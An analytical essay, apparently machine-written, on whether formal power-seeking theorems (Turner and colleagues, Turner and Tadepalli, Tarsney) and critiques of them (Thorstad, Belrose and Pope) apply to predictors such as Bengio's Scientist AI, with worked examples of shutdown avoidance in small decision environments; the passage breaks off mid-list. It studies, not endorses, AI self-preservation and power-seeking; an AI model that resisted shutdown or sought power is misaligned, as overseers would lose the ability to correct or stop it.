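# Whether Formal Power-Seeking Theorems Apply to Predictive and Non-Optimizing Systems

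## Reward maximizers, predictors and samplers

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how decision-makers behave across many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known one, which applies to idealized agents that collect as much reward as their environment allows. The paper proves that in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions (rules that assign a score to each state of the world), at least when the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run.

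Consider a system that receives the day's weather measurements each evening and outputs only the probability of rain tomorrow. Its designers trained it only to be accurate. Does the theorem give any reason to expect that this system, or a much more capable one of the same kind, would resist being switched off?

### The informal thesis

Turner and colleagues set out to formalize an argument that others had made informally. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so letting anyone switch it off would be very bad for its goal. It will act to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

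*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers internally. The definition therefore excludes any system with no goal in the world, whatever its architecture. Omohundro did argue that almost every sufficiently powerful system will converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent through learning and self-improvement. But his argument assumes a system that already changes itself in the service of a goal, so it gives no separate reason to expect a system without a goal to develop one.

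Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the clearest example. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to continue existing if it could still advance that goal later. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but we would not normally say that people have a drive to do it.

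The thesis gives no way to count goals, so "a wide range" has no precise meaning, and it assumes that the system is an agent with a final goal. Some researchers dismissed the worry as anthropomorphism, and Turner and colleagues presented their formal theory as a way to clarify that dispute. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether the thesis holds for agents whose basic desires are picked at random.

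### States, actions and rewards

The theorem about shutdown is stated for a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The model has a set of *states*, which are the ways the world can be, and a set of *actions*. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the world reached its present state.

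Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A state is a complete configuration of the maze, the ghosts and the player, and an action is a move of the joystick. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters "game over", a *terminal state*, which means that every action leads straight back to the same state. Models of practical tasks often represent shutdown as a terminal state too.

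A smaller example makes the remaining terms easier to understand. A robot stands in a hall. It can enter a charging dock next door, enter a stairwell that leads to a workshop, or press its own off switch. It can stay in the dock or the workshop indefinitely and can walk back from either, but the off state is terminal, so the robot can't leave it.

A *policy* names an action for every state, for example "from the hall take the stairs, from the stairwell go on to the workshop, in the workshop stay put". A *reward function* R attaches a number to every state. Let the workshop be worth 3 for each step the robot spends there, the dock 1, and everything else 0. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. If the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of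 its policy is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and where the transitions involve chance, one takes the average of this sum over the possible paths. An *optimal policy* is one whose value no other policy exceeds, from any state. A reward maximizer, in the strict sense, is a system that follows an optimal policy.

From the hall, going to the dock and staying there is worth γ/(1 − γ). The workshop gives three times the reward but is one step further away, so going there and staying is worth 3γ²/(1 − γ). The dock is worth more at γ = 0.25 (0.33 versus 0.25), but the workshop is worth more at γ = 0.9 (24.3 versus 9). The optimal choice changes at γ = 1/3, so the same robot, with the same building and rewards, acts differently depending on how much future rewards count.

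As with the chess robot, the optimal policy does not press the off switch at either discount rate, although the reward function contains no bonus for survival. An equally simple reward function, which gives the robot 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, makes it optimal to press the switch at once. Optimal policies therefore don't avoid shutdown for every reward function. A theorem can only claim that they do for most, and that claim depends on how the reward functions are counted. In the Pac-Man illustration, Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement fixed, discard the game's usual score, and ask what would be optimal as the reward function varies.

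### Probabilities, random draws and beliefs

A *predictor* is a system trained to assign probabilities to statements, such as "it will rain tomorrow", or to the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. Large language models begin as predictors of the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word.

Predictors are usually trained to minimize *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of evenings that look like this one. Reporting 0.7 on all of them gives an average loss of 0.61, the lowest of any report. Reporting 0.8 gives an average of 0.64, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.76. Log loss therefore rewards a forecaster for reporting the actual frequency, as long as the report does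 not itself change what happens.

That proviso hardly matters for weather, but it shows the difference between an output and an outcome. An *output* is what a system produces, here the number 0.7. An *outcome* is a state of the world, or a history of states, that the system's behaviour causes, such as an empty picnic ground after everybody has read the forecast. Log loss compares an output with weather that the forecast did not cause, whereas the robot's reward function scores the states that the robot's actions lead to.

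A *sampler* draws its outputs at random from a probability distribution. Suppose a language model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "rain", 0.3 for "snow" and 0.2 for "hail". A sampler outputs "hail" one time in five, whereas a program that always takes the most probable word outputs "rain" every time. The distribution can also come from a reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes generative flow networks, which are trained to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward. If three candidate designs have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, an ideal network produces them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, whereas a reward maximizer produces the first design every time.

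The remaining two terms come from Bayesian statistics. A *prior* is a set of probabilities over theories before the data come in, and a *posterior* is the updated set after the data come in. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability that theory gave to the data, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a drawer holds ten coins, nine fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses three heads in a row. The probability of this is 0.125 for a fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, so the products are 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 0.1/0.2125, or about 0.47, up from a prior of 0.1.

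To predict the fourth toss, we average the two theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 1, or about 0.74. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. Given the prior, the data and the question, Bayes' rule allows only one correct answer. This sum is easy to do by hand for two theories, but nobody can do it for every theory that might explain a large body of data, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the result.

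### Three senses of "non-optimizing"

Theorems about optimal policies may apply even to forecasters and samplers described as "non-optimizing", because that word can mean at least three things.

"Non-optimizing" can mean that the system does not always choose the best option. The sampler that occasionally emits "hail" is non-optimizing in this sense. So is a beginner at chess, who often misses good moves but is still trying to win. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that in high-dimensional environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalize. If failing to choose the best option were enough to make the results inapplicable, they would apply to hardly any real systems, not even those that everyone would describe as pursuing a goal.

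It can also mean that the system has no goal. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. On their account, a classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, and neither does a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text, although further training or a suitable prompt can supply a goal. They add that a classifier whose training puts double weight on one class does have a preference. In the weather example, doubling the weight on rainy days moves the best report from 0.7 to about 0.82. This biases the output, but it is less clear than their example suggests that the bias amounts to a preference for a rainier world, or for any outcome at all.

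Lacking a goal and failing to choose the best option are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other. The chess beginner has a goal but plays badly. A program that always emits the most probable next word picks the top-scoring option every time, but the language model that supplies the scores has no goal by the definition just given.

Finally, "non-optimizing" can mean that no optimization process produced the system. A tide table calculated by hand from astronomical formulas is non-optimizing in this sense, but a trained predictor is not, because training searches for a function that scores well on an objective. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe learning as an optimization problem. A trained predictor can therefore be non-optimizing in at most two ways, by failing to choose the best option or by lacking a goal.

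Some of the strongest worries about predictors concern how they are trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) discusses the objection that a capable system trained to minimize prediction error might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. Accuracy would then be its goal, and staying switched on would help it achieve that goal. The paper also discusses the possibility that training produces an *inner optimizer*, a learned component that searches for ways to reach some goal, perhaps one that the training objective never rewarded. Both are arguments that the predictor has a goal because optimization produced it. That may be right for some kinds of training, but the use of optimization isn't enough to show it without an argument about what the training selects for.

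This question matters because several researchers hope to get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that have no goals. The most developed proposal is Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate the probability of statements about the world without preferring any state of the world to another. Their 2026 paper lists Turner and colleagues' result among the arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization. The proposal therefore depends on the predictor not being a goal-directed optimizer.

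Three claims about a forecaster need different evidence. The first is that a power-seeking theorem does not cover it, because the theorem's assumptions about how a system chooses do not hold. The second is that the theorem covers the forecaster but has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. The theorem might establish only that some outputs are more common than others across the possible settings, which need not be worrying in a weather forecast. The third is that the forecaster is safe. This does not follow from either of the others, because a system can do harm without seeking power. A forecaster with no stake in the outcome can still mispredict a flood or give a criminal accurate information. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers neither honest mistakes nor deliberate misuse.

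## What the theorem about optimal policies assumes

Whether the theorem covers a weather forecaster depends on the assumptions in its proof. Most of these are about the environment, and only one is about how the agent chooses.

### Options as visits to states

For a given policy and starting state, Turner and colleagues first add up the agent's visits to each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. The resulting list is the policy's *visit distribution*. Suppose the robot in the hall goes to the workshop and stays there, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Its list is 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the stairwell and 8.1 for the workshop. If it settles in the dock instead, the list is 1 for the hall and 9 for the dock.

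The value of a policy is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward of its state. For the workshop policy, this is 3 × 8.1 = 24.3, as before. Rewards enter only in this step. The lists available from a given state depend only on the layout of the environment, so the set of lists can formally represent the agent's options there.

Some options are never strictly better than all the alternatives, whatever the rewards. For example, an agent that can stay at either of two places never does strictly better by alternating between them than by settling in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options *dominated*, and much of the proof can ignore them.

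### POWER

One common view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number. The POWER of a state is the average, over many reward functions, of the best value the agent could attain from it, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step. Without it, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

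The paper's running example has eight states, described here with everyday names. The start state has three exits. One leads directly to shutdown, which is terminal. Another leads through an entrance into a left room with a desk and a window. The agent can stay at the left desk indefinitely, but from the left window it can only go back to the desk. The last exit leads through an entrance into a right room, which is the same except that the agent can also stay at the window. Let every state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

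One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward at every step, so it averages 1/2. An agent at the right desk can settle at the desk or the window, whichever has the higher reward, so it averages 2/3. An agent at the left desk can have the window's reward only on every other step, starting with the next one. At γ = 0.9, those steps carry 52.6 per cent of the total weight. The agent gets the larger of the two rewards on those steps and the desk's reward on the rest, so it averages 0.526 × 2/3 + 0.474 × 1/2, or about 0.588.

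| State | Average optimal value at γ = 0.9 | After subtracting the state's own reward | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.500 |
| Left desk | 5.79 | 5.29 | 0.588 |
| Right desk | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.667 |

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The ranking in the table depends on how the rewards were drawn. If the agent is certain to have the reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, then shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the right desk has a POWER of 0. There are infinitely many reward functions, so saying that the right desk gives more power "for most reward functions" requires a way to count them.

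Turner and colleagues count within *orbits*. Take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which number. The orbit is the set of all the reward functions that such shuffling can produce. They then compare the count to a vote. Going right is optimal "for most" reward functions, relative to going left, if every orbit contains at least as many members that favour right as members that favour left. Members that favour neither don't count. (The formal definition uses probability distributions over reward functions, but a single reward function is a special case.)

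The proof swaps the rewards of the two entrances, those of the two desks, and those of the two windows. If going left was strictly better before the swap, going right is strictly better after it, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left one. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favors going left has its own counterpart that favors going right.

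The theorem establishes less than the word "most" suggests. Of the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, three favour going left, three favour going right, and the two that reward the start state or shutdown favour neither. The theorem allows this tie, because it guarantees only that at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour going right as going left. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the larger set has an extra undominated option, such as staying at the right window, then in some orbits strictly more reward functions favour going right. But the definition of "most" doesn't specify how large the majority has to be.

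### From keeping options open to avoiding shutdown

Proposition 6.9 in the paper generalizes the comparison of the two rooms. Suppose the options behind one action contain a relabelled copy of the options behind another. Then the action with more options tends to lead to higher POWER, provided the agent can't return to its current state after taking the other action. It also tends to be optimal, provided the agent can reach the states behind these two actions only by taking one of them or an equivalent action. Both results hold at every discount rate.

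The result about shutdown doesn't follow directly from the proposition, because no relabelling turns the path to shutdown into the path left. An agent that shuts down immediately reaches the state where it will remain, whereas an agent that goes left has to cross the entrance first. The result can also be false. Suppose every state has a reward of 1 except for a single state with 0, and the discount rate is strictly between 0 and 1. If the 0 falls on the left entrance or the left desk, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't. The reverse happens only if the 0 falls on shutdown itself. In this orbit, shutdown therefore beats going left under at least twice as many reward functions as the reverse.

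Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem because it concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, so the few steps needed to reach a state don't affect the average. Turner and colleagues summarize each policy by the fraction of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, which they call a *recurrent state distribution*. If one set of these distributions contains a relabelled copy of another, and all the other undominated distributions involve different states, then average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

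Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in a different state, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the first. They may still pass through it, as a robot might cross the centre of a room many times without stopping there for good. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so policies that tend not to end up in one also tend not to enter it. The paper therefore argues that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

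In the example, an agent that maximizes average reward prefers shutdown under one of the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state, and prefers staying on under four. It is indifferent under the other three, which reward the start state or an entrance, because it can't remain in those states. If the rewards are instead drawn independently from a uniform distribution, shutdown is optimal for this agent about 24 per cent of the time. For an agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0), the figure is a third, because shutdown and the two entrances are equally likely to have the highest reward.

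### Gaining power as a detour

An optimal agent may pass up the state with the most POWER, despite what the paper's title might suggest. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, going north is optimal only a third of the time.

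A traveller with the same odds shows how this can happen. She wants to settle in one of three towns, each equally likely to be her favourite, and would rather arrive sooner. The north-east road leads to a junction with roads to two of the towns. The north road leads to a station, from which she can go directly to the third town or to the junction. The station leaves all three towns open, so it gives her more power. But in two cases out of three her favourite is one of the towns beyond the junction, and the station is a detour. POWER measures how much value a position makes available on average, which can differ from how often an agent would want to go there.

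When two actions lead to separate regions with no way to cross between them, and one region's long-run options contain a copy of the other's, entering the region with more options tends both to increase POWER and to be optimal for average reward. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

### Testing the premises

The theorem requires a finite environment and an agent that knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable. A robot that can't tell the left entrance from the right one can't follow a policy that treats them differently, so some of the options in the proof aren't available to it.

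The theorem assumes that reward depends only on the state, so the path that led there can affect reward only if the state description records it. The results therefore depend on what the modeller includes in a state. In online debate about the paper, a critic pointed out that adding a log of past actions to each state means no state ever recurs, and the environment can become a tree in which every position has the same number of branches. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every state in such a tree has the same POWER, although the physical situation is unchanged.

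Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related objection with an example he calls Dreamland. The example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will tend to enter it. If one accepts this, giving agents a Dreamland is an easy technical fix for shutdown avoidance. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons counting states. The mathematics still holds, since most agents in that model really would tend to enter the larger network. But the example undermines using the count to predict what agents will do, unless their rewards could plausibly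 distinguish between the states.

The sets of options must also match exactly after relabelling. Critics in the online debate argued that this requirement excludes far more environments than the informal claims about the theorems suggested, and they named chance, cycles and reversible actions as obstacles.

Chance is the most serious of these. Suppose one door leads to a kitchen with probability 0.7 and a cellar with probability 0.3, while another leads to a study with probability 0.6 and an attic with probability 0.4. Relabelling the rooms can't make the two doors match, because their probabilities differ. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for environments with chance, but they acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the matching condition of theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. They leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

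Cycles violate the theorem's assumption only when they have no counterpart. An agent that cycles through three states spends a third of its time in each, and no relabelling of the states can make this match a cycle of two. In the example, the left room's cycle between the desk and the window does not violate the assumption, because the right room also contains a cycle of two states.

The robot in the hall can reverse its move to the dock by walking back, and then take the stairs. It can therefore reach the workshop through either the door to the dock or the door to the stairwell, which violates the condition under which proposition 6.9 shows that an action is optimal for most reward functions. The proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the robot might still favour the dock over the off switch for most reward functions, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

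The corollary about shutdown is much less demanding. It requires that the agent can guarantee that it settles in the shutdown state, and can instead guarantee that it settles in at least one other state. The robot in the hall satisfies this, so most of the objections about matching don't affect the corollary. But the corollary also assumes that the agent maximizes average reward, and that assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance at every step of breaking down for good, and that a broken robot counts as off. Every policy then ends in the off state eventually and has the same long-run average reward, so the corollary no longer applies. An agent that discounts future reward could still have a strong reason to avoid the off switch before it breaks down, but the corollary doesn't cover such agents. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly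 increases POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimality to future work.

The remaining premise, that the agent follows an optimal policy, is the only one about how the agent chooses. The others describe the states, the transitions, and the rewards and how they add up, so they can all hold whatever the agent does. If the agent in the example were wired to shut down at once regardless of its reward function, the environment would still be finite and observable, the right room would still contain a copy of the left one, and each policy would have the same average reward as before. But the agent would shut down for all 40,320 ways of assigning eight different rewards to the eight states. The symmetry of the environment affects behaviour only if the agent's choices respond to rewards.

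The definition of POWER also assumes optimality. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They describe an environment where a left branch leads to two end states that are easy to find, and a right branch leads to three, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards and complete knowledge, the right branch is worth 3/4 on average and the left branch 2/3. But the right branch is worth only 1/2 to an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions, so that agent would do better to go left, away from the state with more POWER. An appendix defines a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent can actually find, but the main theorems don't use it. Turner and Tadepalli later replaced optimality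 with a weaker condition on how the agent chooses.

### From a count to a prediction

If all the premises hold, at least as many members of each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. To predict what a particular agent will do, one also needs to know how likely each member is. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that their "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, and that some members may be more likely than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

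Thorstad argues that the count can be interpreted in two ways and that neither gives a prediction by itself. The first interpretation is that the count describes how a particular agent reasons. An agent maximizes the rewards it has, and its calculation already includes any uncertainty about them, so it has no reason to care what would be optimal if someone shuffled them. The second is that the count describes how easily the agent might have turned out differently. This requires assuming that a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced a shuffled version of the intended rewards, an assumption that needs an argument when human designers are trying to get the rewards right.

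Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a man who meets an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Most ways of reassigning those four values among the actions would make a crime the best option. But this doesn't mean that he is likely to commit one, or that he was lucky to have the values he has. Adding more crimes as options increases the number of permutations that favor a crime without making him more dangerous.

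The example is a reason not to treat permutations as equally likely, but it doesn't show how reliable AI training is. Upbringing has a long record of producing people who don't murder strangers, and training has no comparable record with highly capable AI systems. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that only a very small set of objective functions would lead a system that maximizes over outcomes to choose a non-catastrophic one, and that it is probably hard to get into that set. If he is right, even careful designers might fail, but the theorem doesn't establish that goals are this hard to specify.

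Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this style of reasoning more generally in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly disputed the argument that training will probably produce a system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals, because more possible goals lead to pretence than to honest cooperation. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that trained neural networks almost always fail on new data, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Yet trained networks often do well on new data. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to the result.

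Defenders of counting arguments replied that the parallel counts the wrong things. They would count the parameter settings or programs that training could produce and give simple ones more weight, in which case functions that generalize may get a large share of the total. This is a reasonable defence of counting in general, but it doesn't support the orbit count, which gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight. A reward function such as "the number of clean rooms" has a short description, while most of its permutations assign numbers to states with no apparent pattern, so weighting by simplicity would favour the original over most of them.

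Thorstad identifies a further gap in the instrumental convergence thesis, between *Goal Realization*, the claim that some things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and *Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

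Turner and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal, so in their model it pursues power whenever doing so best serves its goals. The reward function has to include everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and the agent takes the action that is best by that standard. Applying the result to a real system would require showing that the system chooses in this way, or in a similar enough way. Even then, POWER is only the ability to achieve one's own goals. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

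His exposition contains a mistake. He leaves out corollary 6.14 to keep the mathematics manageable, and derives shutdown avoidance at every discount rate from the result about keeping options open. The reward function with a single 0 is a counterexample to that version. The mistake doesn't affect his objections, which concern how the count is used rather than how it is proved.

### A partial defence

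In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to recover what is right about the thesis without relying on rewards that add up over time. His agents move through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome. An agent's options at any point are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. He assumes the agent's goals come from a random process that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of goals, and almost never produces complete indifference.

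Tarsney proves that if one position offers all the options of another and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the position with more options. If the larger set of options extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. He suggests that survival usually fits this pattern, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the outcome it would have got by being destroyed. When the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as with the two rooms, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely.

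He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Which position gives more power depends on what kind of goals agents tend to have, so we can't tell if we know nothing about those goals.

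Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney expects the thesis to have limited predictive use in a world where many agents limit each other's power. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals make such power attractive unless seeking it has very serious downsides or the alternative is already very good. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and he leaves open whether aligning them will be hard.

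Tarsney's framework covers goals and situations that the 2021 theorem doesn't, but it makes a similar assumption about how agents choose, which is that they all maximize expected utility. He calls this assumption substantive and is sceptical of the argument that sufficient optimization would force any agent to satisfy it.

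## Choice rules that need not be optimal

Turner and colleagues' theorem and Tarsney's results both concern agents that always take their best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) weakens that assumption, so its theorem covers agents that settle for a good enough option, choose partly at random, or even aim for the worst outcome.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes a decision-maker by its *choice rule*, a function that takes a parameter and gives the probability of selecting each option. Claims about what the rule does "for most settings" refer to settings of this parameter, called the *targeting parameter*. In the theorem about optimal policies it was the reward function, but it can be anything that one can permute.

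### The ghost, the cherry and the apple

Turner and Tadepalli reduce Pac-Man to a single choice. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The game ends with one of these three outcomes, and a utility function assigns each a number.

Let the three utilities be 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them. An agent that maximizes utility goes to the ghost in the two assignments that give the ghost 10, and it survives in the other four.

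Suppose the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry the best outcome, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple the best outcome. The same two swaps work when the cherry is worth 0 and the apple 5. The swaps therefore turn two orders that lead to death into four different orders that lead to survival.

This argument relies on the choice changing when the utilities change, but not on the agent picking the best outcome.

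### Retargetability

Let A be the set that contains only the ghost, and B the set that contains the two fruits. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the rule selects something in A when the targeting parameter is θ. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a single permutation φ that reverses the choice whenever the rule favours A:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

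Here φ·θ is the parameter after the permutation. For the maximizer, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's is enough. Simple retargetability guarantees that at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A, which is the sense of "most" used in the theorem about optimal policies.

A stronger condition gives a larger majority. A rule is *multiply retargetable*, with multiplicity n, if for every orbit one can choose n permutations that meet three requirements:

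- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- Every parameter produced in this way is one that the rule can accept as input.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then favour B as favour A. Applying one of the permutations to every A-favouring parameter in an orbit gives an equal number of parameters that favour B, because a permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one. Each of the n permutations gives a set of this size, and the sets don't overlap, so the orbit contains at least n parameters that favour B for each one that favours A.

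The theorem fails without the ban on overlap. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, a peculiar rule could send Pac-Man to the ghost for (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and to a fruit for the other three orders. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's utility always turns a fatal order into a safe one, so two permutations work. But both produce the same three safe orders, so the split is three to three instead of two to one. An appendix to the paper uses an example of this kind to show that a condition against overlap is needed.

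Retargetability also depends on which inputs are permitted. If the designers would only enter utility functions that give the ghost 10, the two permitted orders both lead to death. No permitted swap changes that, so the maximizer isn't retargetable over this set of inputs. Restricting the inputs could help the designers if they could reliably exclude the utility functions that lead to power-seeking.

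Theorem 3.6 also shows how large the majority is, which the earlier work had left open. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to the environment with shutdown, a left room and a right room. An agent that maximizes average reward can stay forever at the left desk, the right desk or the right window instead of shutting down. Therefore, at least three times as many members of an orbit strictly favour avoiding shutdown as strictly favour shutting down. For the reward functions that give 1 to a single state, the actual ratio was four to one. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

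### Minimizers, Boltzmann choosers and satisficers

Turner and Tadepalli apply three other rules to the same six orders. A utility *minimizer* picks the outcome with the lowest utility. A *Boltzmann chooser* picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility divided by a temperature T. It nearly always picks the best outcome when T is low, and its choices are close to uniformly random when T is high. A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold.

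The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives, with a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 3. The last row is the average over the six orders.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
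| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser each favour survival in four of the six orders and death in the other two. The minimizer favours survival in a different four from the other two choosers, because it dies only when the ghost is worth least.

Under the satisficer, Pac-Man has an even chance of dying whenever the ghost is worth 10 or 5, because the ghost is then one of two outcomes above the threshold. Survival is more likely than death in two orders, equally likely in four, and less likely in none. According to the paper's caption, survival is strictly more likely in two-thirds of the orders under every rule, which is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that survival be strictly more likely in at least twice as many orders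 as death is, and two is at least twice zero.

These different rules give similar results because none of them treats the ghost differently from the fruits except through its utility. When each of the three outcomes takes each utility equally often, each is therefore chosen a third of the time overall. Two of the outcomes require survival, so Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time on average. The choice rule affects which orders of the utilities lead to death, but not this average.

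Theorem 3.6 doesn't guarantee anything about this average, since it counts the parameters that favour each set and ignores by how much. For example, a rule could kill Pac-Man with probability 0.99 in the two orders where the ghost is worth 10, and with probability 0.49 in the other four. It would favour survival in four of the six orders and meet the definition with multiplicity two, but averaged over all six orders, Pac-Man would die about 66 per cent of the time. A rule can only do this if it treats the ghost specially, and none of the four rules in the table does.

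### Rules that depend only on expected utility

An option need not lead to a single outcome for certain. Turner and Tadepalli let it be a lottery, such as a 70 per cent chance of the cherry and a 30 per cent chance of the apple, and value it by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Their proposition A.11 covers seven rules for choosing among such options:

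- *Rational choice*, which asks whether a set of options contains an optimal one.
- *Random choice among the optimal options*, which differs from the first rule only when there are ties.
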